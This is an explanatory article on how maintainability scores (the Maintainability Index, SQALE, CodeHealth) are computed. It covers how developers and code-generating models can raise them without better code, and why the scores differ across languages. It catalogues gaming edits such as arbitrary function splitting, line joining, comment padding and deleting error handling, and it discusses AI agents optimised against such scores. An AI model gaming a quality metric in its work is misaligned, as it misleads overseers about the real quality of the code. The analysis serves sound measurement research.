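# Gaming maintainability scores across programming languages: developers and code-generating models

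## What maintainability scores measure, and what it means to game one

A maintainability score is a number that a software tool computes from a program's source code to estimate how easily people will be able to change the program later. Companies use these scores to decide which parts of an old system to repair first, or to choose between two products that do the same job. *Challenges in Comparing Code Maintainability across Different Programming Languages* (Ponsard, Ospina and Darquennes, 2024) gives both examples, drawn from fifteen years of code audits in Wallonia. Researchers and tool vendors now apply the same scores to code that large language models write, often in several programming languages at once, and some use the scores to choose which code to keep. Once people base decisions on a score, raising it becomes a goal in itself, and there may be easier ways to raise it than writing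 better code.

### Maintainability, and why tools estimate it

The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 (ISO, 2023) lists nine characteristics of software quality, including maintainability. It defines maintainability as a product's capability "to be modified by the intended maintainers with effectiveness and efficiency", as quoted on arc42, a software architecture site. Modifications include corrections, improvements and adaptations to a new environment. The Words "intended maintainers" tie maintainability to particular people. According to a technical report that arc42 quotes, the work a change takes may depend on who does it and how skilled they are.

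The standard divides maintainability into five parts. Modularity means that changing one component does not affect the others. Reusability means that a component can be used in more than one system. Analysability is how easy it is to find what to change and predict the effects. Modifiability is how easy it is to make the change without adding defects, and testability is how easy it is to check the change afterwards.

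None of this yields a number. Molnar and Motogna (2020) complained in *Longitudinal Evaluation of Open-Source Software Maintainability* that the 2011 edition gave no formal way to assign one. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25023, does supply measures. Two from the draft of its new edition, ISO (2026), illustrate the difficulty. "Modification efficiency" compares the time changes took with the time expected, so a repair planned for four hours that takes six has a ratio of 1.5. "Acceptable cyclomatic complexity" is the share of a program's modules whose branching stays within a threshold.

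Modification efficiency is close to maintainability itself, but people can't compute it until someone has tried to change the code, which may be months after the author handed it over. People can compute the share of modules within a threshold as soon as the code is written. That share is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what one cares about.

The delay is expensive because most of the money is spent after the handover. Ponsard and colleagues cite estimates that maintenance takes up to 70% of a project's time and resources. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, also attribute most of the lifetime cost to maintenance, and object that most tests of AI coding tools assess code only when it is written. A team that has to judge code on the day it arrives therefore has good reason to want an estimate, even though it can't yet check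 it.

### What the tools count

Three simple counts lie underneath most of the scores. Here is a small program in Python, which adds two numbers and caps the result at ten:

```
x = a + b
if x > 10:
    x = 10
```

Sonar's *Understanding measures and metrics*, the manual for SonarQube, defines *lines of code* as the number of lines that contain something other than whitespace and comments. SonarQube is a widely used static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it and reports rule violations. The lines-of-code count here is 3.

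*Cyclomatic complexity* is the number of independent paths through the code. SonarQube computes it as one plus the number of conditional branches. The program has a single "if", so its complexity is 2, with one path where the cap applies and one where it does not.

*Halstead volume* measures size differently, by counting operators (symbols and keywords such as "+" and "if") and operands (names and values). It multiplies the total number of these tokens by the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct ones. The line "x = a + b" has five tokens, all distinct, so its volume is 5 × log2(5), or about 11.6. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of that size, so the volume is a rough count of the information in the text. The whole program has twelve tokens, eight of them distinct, so its volume is 12 × 3 = 36. A tool that also counts the colon as an operator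 gives 41.2.

Renaming variables doesn't change any of the three counts, although most maintainers would much prefer "total", "price" and "tax" to x, a and b.

### Three families of score

The Maintainability Index (MI), which Oman and Hagemeister introduced in 1992, starts from a constant and subtracts weighted amounts for Halstead volume, cyclomatic complexity and lines of code. Some versions add a bonus for comments. In Microsoft's *Code metrics*, the index runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better, and scores of 20 or more are green, for "good maintainability". Microsoft made the green band wide so that a red mark would signal a problem with high confidence. The colours were meant to flag suspicious code, so researchers who rank a model that scores 71 above one that scores 65 are using the index for a finer comparison.

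SQALE, the method behind SonarQube's maintainability rating, divides the estimated time to repair a program by the estimated time to write it. A lower result, called the technical debt ratio, is better. Each rule has a repair time. Sonar's *SQALE the ultimate quality model to assess technical debt* gives the example of four violations at ten minutes each, which add up to 40 minutes of debt. By default, SonarQube assumes that each line takes 30 minutes to write. The manual works through a program with 122,563 minutes of debt and 63,987 lines. Its ratio is 6.4%, which rates a B because an A requires 5% or less.

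Because the size of the program is in the denominator, adding useless code can improve the rating. If the team doubled that program with lines that broke no rule and did nothing useful, the debt would stay the same, the ratio would fall to 3.2%, and the B would become an A. But padding a function in the same way lowers its MI.

CodeHealth, CodeScene's commercial score, is a weighted combination of code smells, which are patterns that a rule treats as signs of poor maintainability. It runs from 10 for healthy code down to 1. CodeScene's *Code Health* lists smells such as nested "if" statements, copied logic that developers repeatedly have to change in several places, and the "Brain Method", a long, complex function on which the rest of a module depends. The score covers more than the MI but still includes simple counts. Cyclomatic complexity defines the smell "Complex Method", and large files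 lose points for their length. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) cites earlier studies in which files with low CodeHealth had more defects and took longer to develop. Borg works at CodeScene.

### Goodhart's law, gaming and unearned scores

A correlation of that kind holds for the code in which researchers found it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". This is now called Goodhart's law. Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the regularity may be real, but it depends on the institutions in force when people collected the data, and control changes those institutions. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *'Improving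 ratings'* (1997), a paper about the audit of British universities.

Careful developers tend to write short functions with few branches, and such functions tend to be easy to change. This correlation comes from developers who were focused on the code. If they are told to focus on the score instead, they may write short functions without the same care. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind such failures and describes the end state as the point where pushing the metric further is useless or harmful.

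*Gaming* a score means raising it in a way that does not improve, or that harms, what the score stands for. In CodeHealth, for example, a developer can write a comment directive above a function that tells CodeScene to ignore a smell there, or set a rule's weight to zero in a configuration file. CodeScene notes that disabling rules can make the reported score look better, though the code is the same. Some exceptions are legitimate, and CodeScene advises developers to write down why they added each directive. It lists every directive in its review, but someone who reads only the score will not see them. A developer can also game a score without meaning to deceive anyone. Someone who cuts a function in half at an arbitrary point, sincerely trusting the rule, has gamed the score if the halves are no easier to change.

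An *unearned score* is a high score that arises as a side effect, without any attempt to raise it. Improta and colleagues collected human-written functions in Python, Java and C and had three families of models write their own versions from the original descriptions, producing 787,562 pairs. The models' functions had roughly half the lines, half the cyclomatic complexity, and between a third and a half of the Halstead volume. The MI falls as each of these measures rises, so code can score higher just by being shorter. This happens whether the code is short because it is concise or because it leaves out error handling that a working system needs.

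*PreMaQ* (Wakamatsu, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports results consistent with this from four models run on 2,695 Python tasks. The smallest model passed 52.5% of the tests on average, and its code had a mean MI of 71.1. The largest passed 82.0%, and its code had a mean MI of 65.3. The largest model may have written more convoluted code, or correct solutions to hard tasks may need more lines, but the index cannot distinguish between these explanations.

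To tell gaming from unearned scores, an experiment has to compare the code a model writes when asked for a higher score with the code the same model writes when not asked. Gaming is a response to pressure, so it appears as a change after someone asks, while an unearned score is there from the start. Comparing the model's code under pressure with human code would not separate the two.

### How the scores judge AI-generated code

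*Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025), a survey of the research, found that static analysis with predefined metrics is the most common way to judge whether generated code is maintainable. In *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026) list products from Sonar, Codacy and CodeScene that now target generated code. The pressure to raise a maintainability score depends on how people use it.

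The lightest use of a maintainability score is to describe code. *code_transformed* (2025) compared human and model code in C/C++ and Python and concluded that model code tends to be easier to maintain. The human code had the lowest maintainability score in C/C++ and the second lowest in Python. But although most models scored higher than humans in Python, every model's code there had higher cyclomatic complexity, a common warning sign of code that is hard to maintain. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) ran SonarQube on Python solutions and found that model code needed less repair effort overall, although its solutions to competition-level problems sometimes had structural faults that the human code lacked.

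A stronger use of the score is to show it to the model. Hagatulah and colleagues gave an AI agent (a model that can read and edit files and run tools by itself) access to CodeHealth and asked it to improve 24,620 programs in C++, Java and Python. They used the same version of CodeHealth to guide the agent and to measure its success. But to count as a success, a program also had to compile and pass its tests, which the agent could not see. They describe a gain as an improvement under CodeScene's rules, not as proof of better maintainability in general.

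Maintainability scores are also used to choose models and to decide which code changes to accept. Wakamatsu and colleagues predict which of several models will produce the highest-scoring correct code for a task, and pick that model. In *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026), an agent kept a change only when the project's tests passed and CodeHealth rose. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) discusses a merge gate that blocks any change that lowers the score of the files it touches, until someone brings the score back up. The paper argues for cleaning up code provided that the work changes the code's structure "and not only its score", a condition that a gate checking only the score cannot enforce.

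### Three questions

Whether maintainability scores can bear this weight depends on three separate matters, and evidence on one does not settle the others.

To test whether pressure to raise a maintainability score breaks its link to code quality, we need a held-out measure that the developer or model neither saw nor was rewarded for, such as how long a later change takes. A rising score is not enough evidence, because the score rises whether the code improves or someone games it.

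It is unclear whether models raise maintainability scores in the same ways people do. Most of what is known about gaming concerns people, who have colleagues, deadlines and a reputation, and who may have to maintain the code themselves later. If models use different methods, safeguards designed around developers' habits will check for the wrong things.

The same maintainability score can be calculated differently for different languages. ISO allows a different complexity threshold for each programming language, and CodeScene computes between 25 and 30 factors depending on the language. SonarQube adds a point of cyclomatic complexity for every "else if" in ABAP, the language of SAP's business software, and for every lambda expression (a small unnamed function) in C++. When a single target covers several languages, anyone free to choose the language can change the score without changing the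 program's design.

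## How the Maintainability Index is calculated and which edits raise it

The Maintainability Index is easier to analyse than the other scores because anyone can read the formula and calculate how much an edit changes the result. Its inventors derived the formula by fitting a curve to a small amount of code from the 1980s, which explains much of its behaviour.

### How Oman and Hagemeister fitted the index

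In 1992 Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister of the University of Idaho published a catalogue of what makes software maintainable. It covered 92 attributes and 60 metrics from 35 earlier papers, according to *Halstead/McCabe* (2025), a post on the blog Shape of Code. Oman and Hagemeister then published the formula for the Maintainability Index in *Construction and Testing of Polynomials Predicting Software Maintainability* (1994).

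Van Deursen (2014), in *Think Twice Before Using the "Maintainability Index"*, describes how Oman and Hagemeister derived the index. They studied a number of Hewlett-Packard systems from the late 1980s, written in C and Pascal and each between 1,000 and 10,000 lines long. Engineers rated each system's maintainability from 1 to 100. Oman and Hagemeister then computed 40 metrics for each system and used regression, a statistical method, to find the weights that best reproduced the engineers' ratings.

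The index's designers built about 50 regression models and picked a simple one that existing tools could calculate. *Halstead/McCabe* reports that the data came from eight suites of programs averaging 3,568 lines, and says that choosing from 50 models looks like overfitting. With so many models and so few suites, at least one model was likely to match the maintainability ratings partly by luck.

Later checks were still encouraging. Oppedijk (2008), in *Comparison of the SIG Maintainability Model and the Maintainability Index*, lists a correlation of 0.83 between an early version of the index and human assessments (1 would be perfect agreement), and 0.81 in a 1995 follow-up. Other checks covered Fortran and Ada. All of these checks compared the index with maintainers' opinions, not with the time that changes took.

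The engineers also rated whole systems, but tools now report the index for individual functions. A rating of a 5,000-line system is a poor guide to whether one function in it is better than another.

### The formula and its variants

The first version used Halstead effort, a relative of volume, and added 0.99 points for the average number of comment lines. Welker (2001), in *The Software Maintainability Index Revisited*, explains why both terms changed: some academics trusted volume more than effort, and comments had too much influence on the result. The version that most people now use is:

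```
MI = 171 − 5.2 ln(V) − 0.23 CC − 16.2 ln(LOC)
```

V is Halstead volume, CC is cyclomatic complexity, LOC is lines of code and ln is the natural logarithm. V, CC and LOC are averages per module, which normally means per function.

A variant adds a bonus for comments, 50 × sin(√(2.4 × CM)), where CM is the proportion of lines that are comments, from 0 to 1. The bonus climbs steeply and then flattens. Comments on 10% of lines add 23.5 points, 25% adds 35, and no amount adds more than 50. Oppedijk points out that some authors have entered CM as a percentage from 0 to 100, which makes the sine swing up and down. With that mistake, 10% comments would subtract 49 points from a program's score.

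Microsoft removed the comment term from the formula, kept the original weights and multiplied the result by 100/171. It also set all negative scores to 0 because it did not consider differences between very bad scores useful. Van Deursen objects that tool vendors in general copied the weights without recalibrating them, although the Software Engineering Institute, which promoted the index, had advised users to test the fit on each major system.

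The cutoffs have changed. According to van Deursen, *Using metrics to evaluate software system maintainability* (Coleman, Ash and colleagues, 1994) offered 85 and 65 as rule-of-thumb cutoffs for the variant of the formula that includes comments. For the formula without comments, Oppedijk gives a single cutoff of 50. That equals 29 on the scale used in Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming environment, where green starts at 20. A function that scores 25 in Visual Studio is therefore green there but "low" by the older cutoff.

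### What moves the score

Halving a number lowers its natural logarithm by 0.693, whether the number was 400 or 40. A function that loses half its volume and half its lines therefore gains (5.2 + 16.2) × 0.693 = 14.8 raw points, or 8.7 on Microsoft's scale. Complexity enters the formula without a logarithm and with a small weight, so removing one branch adds 0.23 raw points, or 0.13 on Microsoft's scale, if the length stays the same. A developer would have to remove more than 60 branches to match the gain from halving the code.

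Removing a line also raises the score more in a short function than in a long one. Through the lines term alone, removing a line from a ten-line function adds one point on Microsoft's scale, while removing one from a 200-line function adds only 0.05 points, even though most maintainers would rather someone worked on the longer function.

Some good edits lower the score for the same reason. If a developer moves part of a long expression into a well-named variable and a ten-line function grows to eleven lines, the function loses at least 0.9 points. In the lecture slides *Maintainability Index*, Bugayenko quotes Tim Gilboy's warning that longer code can score much lower even when every change has made it clearer.

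Splitting a function shows how much the score can change. Suppose a developer cuts a function with 40 lines, a volume of 1,600 and a complexity of 10 into four equal pieces. Each piece has 12 lines instead of ten because it needs extra code, such as a line that names the function and a line that calls it. Complexity is the number of branches plus one for each function, so the original's nine branches gave it a complexity of 10, while the four pieces total 13 and average 3.25. For simplicity, this example assumes that the volume divides evenly.

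| | Lines | Volume | Complexity | Raw score | Microsoft's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One function | 40 | 1,600 | 10 | 70.6 | 41.3 |
| Average of four functions | 12 | 400 | 3.25 | 98.8 | 57.8 |

The score rises by 16.5 points on Microsoft's scale, although the code has grown to 48 lines and its total complexity has risen from 10 to 13. Of the 28.3 raw points gained, 19.5 come from shorter functions, 7.2 from their lower volume and only 1.6 from their lower complexity.

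The score does not depend on where the developer splits the function. If the original function read a file, checked the data, computed a total and printed it, four functions that each do one of these jobs are a real improvement, because a maintainer can name them, test them and change one without reading the others. If the developer instead cuts every ten lines, each piece may need half a dozen variables from the piece before it, and the maintainer has to read all four in order. Both versions score 58. Welker, who defends the index, calls the bad outcome "fracturing", in which the modules lose their internal coherence and depend more on each other, and the system becomes harder for people to maintain.

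### Other cheap edits

Heitlager, Kuipers and Visser (2007) report in *A Practical Model for Measuring Maintainability* that, in their four years of using the index as consultants, developers dismissed it because they felt they had no control over the value. A developer who works through the formula has quite a lot of control and can change the value by splitting functions, among other ways.

**Joining lines.** The index is calculated from the number of physical lines, so joining lines raises the score. The three-line Python program that adds two numbers and caps the result at ten scores 78 on Microsoft's scale. If the developer moves "x = 10" up beside "if x > 10:", it scores 82, although only the layout has changed. Rewriting it as `x = min(a + b, 10)` raises the score to about 90, and most Python programmers would agree that this code is better. Shortening code improves it when the shorter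 form is also more familiar. Joining the lines of the 40-line function in pairs would add 6.6 points but make it unpleasant to read. Visual Studio also reports the approximate number of executable operations, according to Microsoft's *code metrics values*, and joining lines doesn't change that number.

**Adding comments.** This works only with the variant that has the comment bonus, where it is the easiest edit. A single comment line in the 40-line function adds nearly 12 raw points, most of what halving the code would add. The tool does not check the comment's content, so an outdated comment that misleads maintainers can raise the score as much as one that saves them hours by explaining why a strange-looking line is necessary. Heitlager and colleagues found that most comments were old code that someone had commented out. Oppedijk replies that tools can recognise and skip such code, and that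 generous comments may make a complex passage manageable.

Welker suggests that a person inspect the comments whenever the bonus exceeds 15 points. *Exploring Maintainability Index Variants for Software Maintainability Measurement in Object-Oriented Systems* (2023) lists scores for 45 Java systems with and without the bonus. The bonus adds about 27 to 50 points, so all 45 would need inspection. It can also reverse a ranking. FastJSON scores slightly higher than PowerMock without the bonus (84.3 against 83.6) and 22 points lower with it.

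**Deleting error handling.** Suppose 12 of the 40 lines deal with missing files and malformed input, and contain four of the branches and 30% of the volume. Deleting them adds 5 points on Microsoft's scale. This is a real improvement if the calling code already makes the same checks or if the error cannot happen. Otherwise the next maintainer will have to put the checks back, probably after a failure. Code written without needed checks gets the same unearned points.

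**Moving code to where it is not measured.** Visual Studio mostly ignores code that other programs have generated, so that the score reflects what developers can see and change. A developer could also remove handwritten code from the score by getting the tool to treat it as generated. Halstead's count treats a text string as one operand whatever it contains, so a database query or a script inside a string adds almost nothing to the volume. Microsoft's scale also stops at 0, so once a function has reached 0, a developer can move more code into it without lowering its score and raise the scores of the functions that the code came from. Some moves do help maintainers. For example, a table of tax rates is easier to update in a data file than in the middle of a function.

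**Adding trivial functions.** A developer can leave the 40-line function unchanged and add three functions of three lines each, each with a volume of 20 and no branches. The average length falls to 12.25 lines and the score rises from 41.3 to 57.5, almost the same as for the split, even if nothing calls the new functions. A tool gives this score if it averages the measurements first, as the original definition requires. A tool that scores each function and then averages the scores would give 71.

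This effect occurs in real code even when nobody is trying to produce it. Java programmers by convention write many "getters" and "setters", tiny functions that only read or store one value. When Oppedijk excluded them from the calculation for 43 Java systems, the number of functions fell by 57% and the average raw index fell from 100 to 92. Getters can be useful because they let a developer change how a class stores a value without changing the code that uses it, but they did not make the long functions in those systems any easier to change.

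### How much of the index is size

Most of these edits work by shortening the average function, and there is good evidence that little else affects the score. Oppedijk computed the index for 73 systems in C, C++ and Java, then tried to reproduce it from average lines per function alone. The formula 151.48 − 20.242 ln(LOC) accounted for 99.5% of the variation and put the systems in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.998).

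A system's average could hide differences between individual functions, but *Halstead/McCabe* gets much the same result one method at a time (a method is a function that belongs to a class). The analysis used 730,000 methods from 47 Java projects. It fitted one curve that predicts volume from lines of code and another that predicts complexity, and put both into the formula in place of the real values:

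```
MI from lines alone = 155.91 − 22.6 ln(LOC) − 0.1 LOC^0.71
```

This estimate came within 5% of the true index for 98.6% of the methods and within 10% for 99.7%. The weights on ln(LOC), 20.2 for Oppedijk and 22.6 here, are both close to 21.4, the sum of the two logarithmic weights in the original formula, as expected if volume grows roughly in proportion to the number of lines.

Microsoft's thresholds are lenient. According to the equation, a typical Java method would stay green until it was about 180 lines long and would reach 0 at about 640 lines.

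Van Deursen concludes that most developers would be better off using lines of code, which are easier to understand. He also objects that nobody has explained why the formula has the form it does, that results from C and Pascal programs may not apply to modern languages, and that the experiments reported no statistical significance. The last objection is overstated, because Oppedijk notes that the correlation of 0.83 in the 1994 paper was significant by one standard test, though not by another. Even so, the number of programs was very small.

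Van Deursen's objection to averages is better supported. Most functions in a large system are simple and a few are extremely complex, so the average looks healthy even though, as Heitlager and colleagues argue from experience, the problems are in the complex ones. *Revisiting the Debate*, by Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues, shows how concentrated the work is. It traced the history of 733,577 Java methods in the same 47 projects. In Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data, half of the methods had been revised no more than once, while one had been revised 67 times. A developer can raise Hadoop's average without editing that method.

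Chowdhury and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether code metrics predict anything that size does not. Long methods tend to have more branches and to change more often, so complexity will appear to predict changes even if only length matters. They give the example of an earlier experiment in which developers took less time to read code that followed certain rules, such as limits on nesting. The code that broke the rules was also much longer, which might explain the result by itself.

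Many researchers try to remove the effect of size by dividing a metric by lines of code. Chowdhury and colleagues show that this fails, because complexity per line is still related to length and tends to be higher in short methods. Complexity starts at one, so a one-line method with no branches has a complexity of 1 per line, while a 50-line method with five branches has 0.12. When they used regression to account for size instead, the metrics did help to predict later changes, though how much depended on the length of the methods and the kind of change counted.

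So branching carries information about maintenance that length does not, but it has little effect on the index because the weight on complexity is so small.

Defenders of the index can accept nearly all of this, because if size predicts maintenance effort, then a score that mostly measures size predicts it too. Even critics of the index agree that size matters. Heitlager and colleagues write that a larger system generally takes more effort to maintain. Van Deursen cites a 2012 study of one application that four companies built separately, which found that people had underrated size as a measure of maintainability. Coleman and colleagues claimed only that complexity metrics are good at comparing one part of a system with another. Welker recommends using the index to decide where people should look, and says that a high value does not guarantee maintainable code.

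This defence of the index is reasonable when a team uses it to find suspicious code and nobody is trying to raise the score, but it is much weaker when the score is a target. Heitlager and colleagues' claim that larger systems take more effort is about total size, while the index uses the average size of a function. Developers can lower the average while the total grows, as they did when they turned 40 lines into 48. The finding that long methods tend to change more often than short ones doesn't justify using the score as a target either. If a developer splits a long method into four, the changes it would have needed still have to be made, and they may now touch several functions instead of one.

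## Why a score in one language does not match the same score in another

Developers can also raise a system's average MI by writing it in a different language. Improta and colleagues measured human-written functions from open-source projects and found an average MI, on Microsoft's scale, of 60.6 in Python, 59.8 in Java and 52.1 in C. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in maintainability, because C programmers reserve and release memory by hand and a maintainer has to check that they did it correctly. But much of it comes from C's syntax, the counting tools and the kinds of programs people write in C.

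### Some languages need more text

The small Python program that adds two numbers and caps the result at ten has three lines. In C it usually has four, because most programmers give the closing brace its own line:

```
int x = a + b;
if (x > 10) {
    x = 10;
}
```

According to SciTools' *Halstead Total Operators (N1)*, the commercial analyser Understand counts keywords and punctuation as operators but leaves out closing brackets. By that rule, the program's Halstead volume is 41.2 in Python and 60.9 in C. Together, the extra line and tokens lower the C version's score by 3.9 points on Microsoft's scale. The two programs do the same thing in the same order, and someone who knows both languages would find them equally easy to change.

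The effect is larger over whole projects. The human-written functions that Improta and colleagues measured average 26 lines in C and 13 in Python. This difference in length accounts for about 7 points of the 8.5-point gap between the two languages' scores. Some of the extra lines are braces and declarations, and others do work that the Python functions don't do, but the index treats them all alike.

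Under SQALE, wordy syntax has the opposite effect, because extra lines lower the debt ratio just as padding does. If an analyser finds the same violations in two versions of a program, the version in the wordier language gets the better ratio. Ponsard and colleagues list the estimate of production effort among the obstacles to comparing languages, and advise auditors to use one estimation method throughout. That removes differences between methods, but the wordier language keeps its advantage if the method counts lines.

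### Tools that count different things

The paper *code_transformed* gives the clearest example of a mismatch that syntax cannot explain. It reports that on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, the Python answers of Alibaba's model Qwen3-32B average 22 lines and a Halstead volume of 163. The model's C++ answers average 40 lines and a volume of 2,070, which is less than twice as many lines but nearly 13 times the volume.

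The token counts suggest that this is because many tokens in the Python answers were not counted. The Python answers average 35 tokens, or 1.6 per line, although a line as simple as "x = a + b" already has five. The C++ answers average 336 tokens, or about eight per line. The Python figures for every model and for the human code also show almost exactly twice as many operands as operators. A tool would produce that pattern if it counted only operators between two values, such as "+" and ">", and skipped assignments, keywords and function calls. Under that rule, the three-line Python program has six tokens, its volume falls from 36 to 15.5, and its MI rises by 2.6 points.

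The paper doesn't name the tools that produced its maintainability figures, so this is an inference, but measurements by Improta and colleagues support it. They used the same software to split code in all three of their languages into tokens, and found more volume per line in human-written Python (48) than in C (39). In *code_transformed*, Qwen3-32B's answers have about 7.5 per line in Python and 52 in C++. This second comparison uses C++ instead of C and contest answers instead of library functions, but it is hard to see how either difference could explain why Python has about a seventh of the volume per line here when it had slightly more in the first.

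The branch counts in *code_transformed* look doubtful too. For 200 problems that appear in both languages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers have an average cyclomatic complexity of 9.4 in Python and 11.8 in C++, while human answers average 2.6 and 12.6. People are unlikely to need about five times as many branches to solve the same problem in C++. Contest programmers often write short Python scripts without any functions, and a tool that counted branches only inside functions would miss theirs. If so, the finding that every model writes more complex Python than people do is weak evidence about the models.

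No standard defines which count is right. Heitlager and colleagues noted in 2007 that there was no agreed definition of an operator or an operand in languages such as Java and C#. Sarwar, Tanveer and Sarwar (2009), in *Performance of MI tools in perspective of open source software*, ran several Maintainability Index (MI) tools on open-source systems, found that they behaved differently and called for a standard calculation. Ardito, Coppola and colleagues (2020), in *A Tool-Based Perspective on Software Code Maintainability Metrics*, reviewed 43 studies and found 174 metrics, more than three quarters of which appeared in only one study. They also found 19 tools, but these had gaps in what they could measure in common languages and covered very little in newer ones. A company with a mixed codebase may therefore have to use a different tool for each language.

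Some tool makers have tried to make scores comparable across languages. Codefang's *Understanding Halstead metrics* describes a tool that converts every language into one kind of syntax tree before counting and leaves out items that appear only in declarations. It recommends the results for comparing languages. This method should make the tool's own numbers more consistent with each other, but it doesn't make them comparable with numbers from Understand, which counts by a different rule.

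### How comments lift the Python scores

The comment rates in *code_transformed* are apparently in two different units. Qwen3-32B's rate is 22.12 in Python, which can only be a percentage, and 0.04 in C++, which makes sense only as a fraction (4%).

Comments strongly affect the Python scores because those scores include the comment bonus. Radon's *Introduction to Code Metrics*, the manual of a widely used Python tool, gives a formula that combines the bonus with Microsoft's scale. Radon converts the percentage of comment lines into radians, as if it were an angle in degrees, so 22% becomes 0.39 instead of 0.22 and adds 41 raw points instead of 33. With Qwen3-32B's averages, the formula gives 78.5 with the bonus, close to the paper's 77.3, and 54.5 without it.

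Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, scores 59.0 in Python, 18 points below Qwen3-32B. Only about 1% of its lines are comments. Without the comment bonus, it would score 53.8, almost the same as Qwen3-32B without the bonus. Nearly the whole difference therefore comes from comments, which may or may not help a maintainer. The prompt may also have affected the scores. In a second experiment, on the 200 shared problems, the models were instructed to return only code, without explanations. Qwen3-32B's comment rate there was 5% and its Python score was 61.6.

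*code_transformed* defines a "standard" index that ignores comments and a "custom" index that adds a bonus for them, but its two C++ columns were probably swapped. The custom score should never be lower at these comment rates, yet GPT-4.1's C++ answers, with 12% comments, score 53.3 on the standard index and 38.2 on the custom one. That gap is about the 15 points that a 12% comment rate adds. In Python, both columns seem to include the bonus. As a result, Qwen3-32B's Python answers outscore its C++ answers by 28 points on one index and 35 on the other, but by about 14 without the bonus in either language.

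These problems also affect the comparison between model code and human code. The low ranking of human code in *code_transformed* doesn't match the paper's table for the 200 shared problems, where four of the eleven models score below the human average in Python. In C/C++, five models score below it on the standard index and one on the custom index. The conclusion that model code tends to be easier to maintain is therefore weaker than the text suggests.

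### Rules, thresholds and kinds of program

Scores built from rule violations are also hard to compare across languages, because each language has its own rules. Improta and colleagues used one analyser per language and removed the rules about style, documentation and security, which left 350 rules for Python, 226 for Java and 258 for C. For faults in how a function interacts with its callers and with other software, there were 113 rules in Python, 61 in C and 12 in Java. For faults in concurrent code, where several tasks run at once, there was one rule in Python and 19 in C.

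Some of this is justified, since C programmers can make memory mistakes that Python does not allow. But a Java function can also look cleaner because its analyser checks for fewer problems. Improta and colleagues sorted the violations into shared categories by the kind of correction each needs, which lets them compare the types of fault across languages. They compared the number of violations only within one language and one tool, so that an analyser's false alarms affect human and model code equally.

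A single threshold is stricter in some languages than in others. The MI's weights come from C and Pascal systems of the 1980s, and Microsoft applies the same colour bands to every language it measures. If scores follow a bell curve around the averages that Improta and colleagues report, about half of human-written Python functions would meet a minimum MI of 60, but only a quarter of the C functions would. Microsoft's threshold of 20 avoids this problem only because nearly all functions in all three languages pass it.

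People also use different languages for different work. The human-written C functions come mainly from operating-system kernels and other systems software, where a function often has to check for many kinds of failure. Improta and colleagues kept only C functions whose descriptions had about 25 words or more, to match the quality of the Python and Java descriptions. The C descriptions averaged 39 words and symbols, compared with 25 or 26 for the other two languages. Programmers probably write longer descriptions for functions that do more, so this filter may have selected C functions that are longer than usual.

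*code_transformed* has a similar imbalance. Its breakdown by difficulty implies that the hardest group made up about 10% of the Python problems and 38% of the C++ problems. On the 200 shared problems, Qwen3-32B's C++ answers are 1.6 times as long as its Python answers, instead of 1.9 times, but they still have almost ten times the volume. Harder problems may therefore explain part of the difference in length but very little of the difference in volume.

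### Raising the score by changing the comparison

People can use each of these mismatches to raise a score without improving any code, and most of these methods only work when people use more than one language.

The most direct way to game the score is to choose a language that scores well, or to translate existing code into it. A team that moves a C program to Python might expect to gain several points from the change of syntax alone. Sometimes the move is a good idea, for example if the program doesn't need C's speed and the people who will maintain it know Python better. If they are C programmers, the move raises the score but makes their work harder. An automatic translation can be worse, because the team has to maintain code that none of them wrote.

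A manager can get a similar effect without translating anything, by changing the mix of languages. If half of a project's functions are in C and half in Python, and all of them score the human average for their language, the project's average is 56.3. If the team adds Python functions until only a fifth of the functions are in C, the average rises to 58.9, a gain of about 2.5 points without improving any function. Even if every function became 2 points worse, the average would still rise by half a point. This can happen unintentionally, because teams add Python scripts for testing and data analysis all the time, so a manager who sees the average rise should first check whether the mix has changed.

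The choice of tool can affect a score as much as the choice of language. The manual for Radon lists four versions of the MI, one of which uses base-2 instead of natural logarithms. That change would lower the raw score of Qwen3-32B's Python answers by 34 points, before any comment bonus. The definition of a line can even reverse a ranking. On the 200 shared problems, the human Python answers in *code_transformed* average 36 lines of source code and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average 29. Counting statements instead gives averages of 24 for the human answers and 29 for Claude's. Someone could therefore make Claude's code look shorter or longer than human code by choosing which to count.

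The last choice is what to compare a score with. The code-generating model DeepSeek-Coder wrote its own versions of the functions that Improta and colleagues had collected. The table shows the model's average MI in each language and how many standard deviations (a measure of how widely the human scores spread) it is above the human average.

| Language | Human average | Standard deviation | DeepSeek-Coder average | Lead in standard deviations |
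|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 60.6 | 10.3 | 69.9 | 0.9 |
| Java | 59.8 | 10.3 | 66.0 | 0.6 |
| C | 52.1 | 11.7 | 68.2 | 1.4 |

DeepSeek-Coder's Python has a better raw score than its C, but its C is clearly better when each score is compared with the human average for that language. A vendor could honestly publish either ranking. The second seems fairer because it corrects for the lower scores that people get in C, but it also rewards the model for writing C functions of 7 lines where people wrote 26. Neither ranking takes into account whether the short functions do everything the long ones did.

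Readers can also make a false comparison by accident if they copy only the scores. The same study reports results for "OpenAI GPT" in all three languages, but that label refers to ChatGPT for Python and Java and to gpt-oss-20B for C. Improta and colleagues found that the two models write code differently, and they drew no cross-language conclusions that depend on treating them as one model.

### Adjusting for the language

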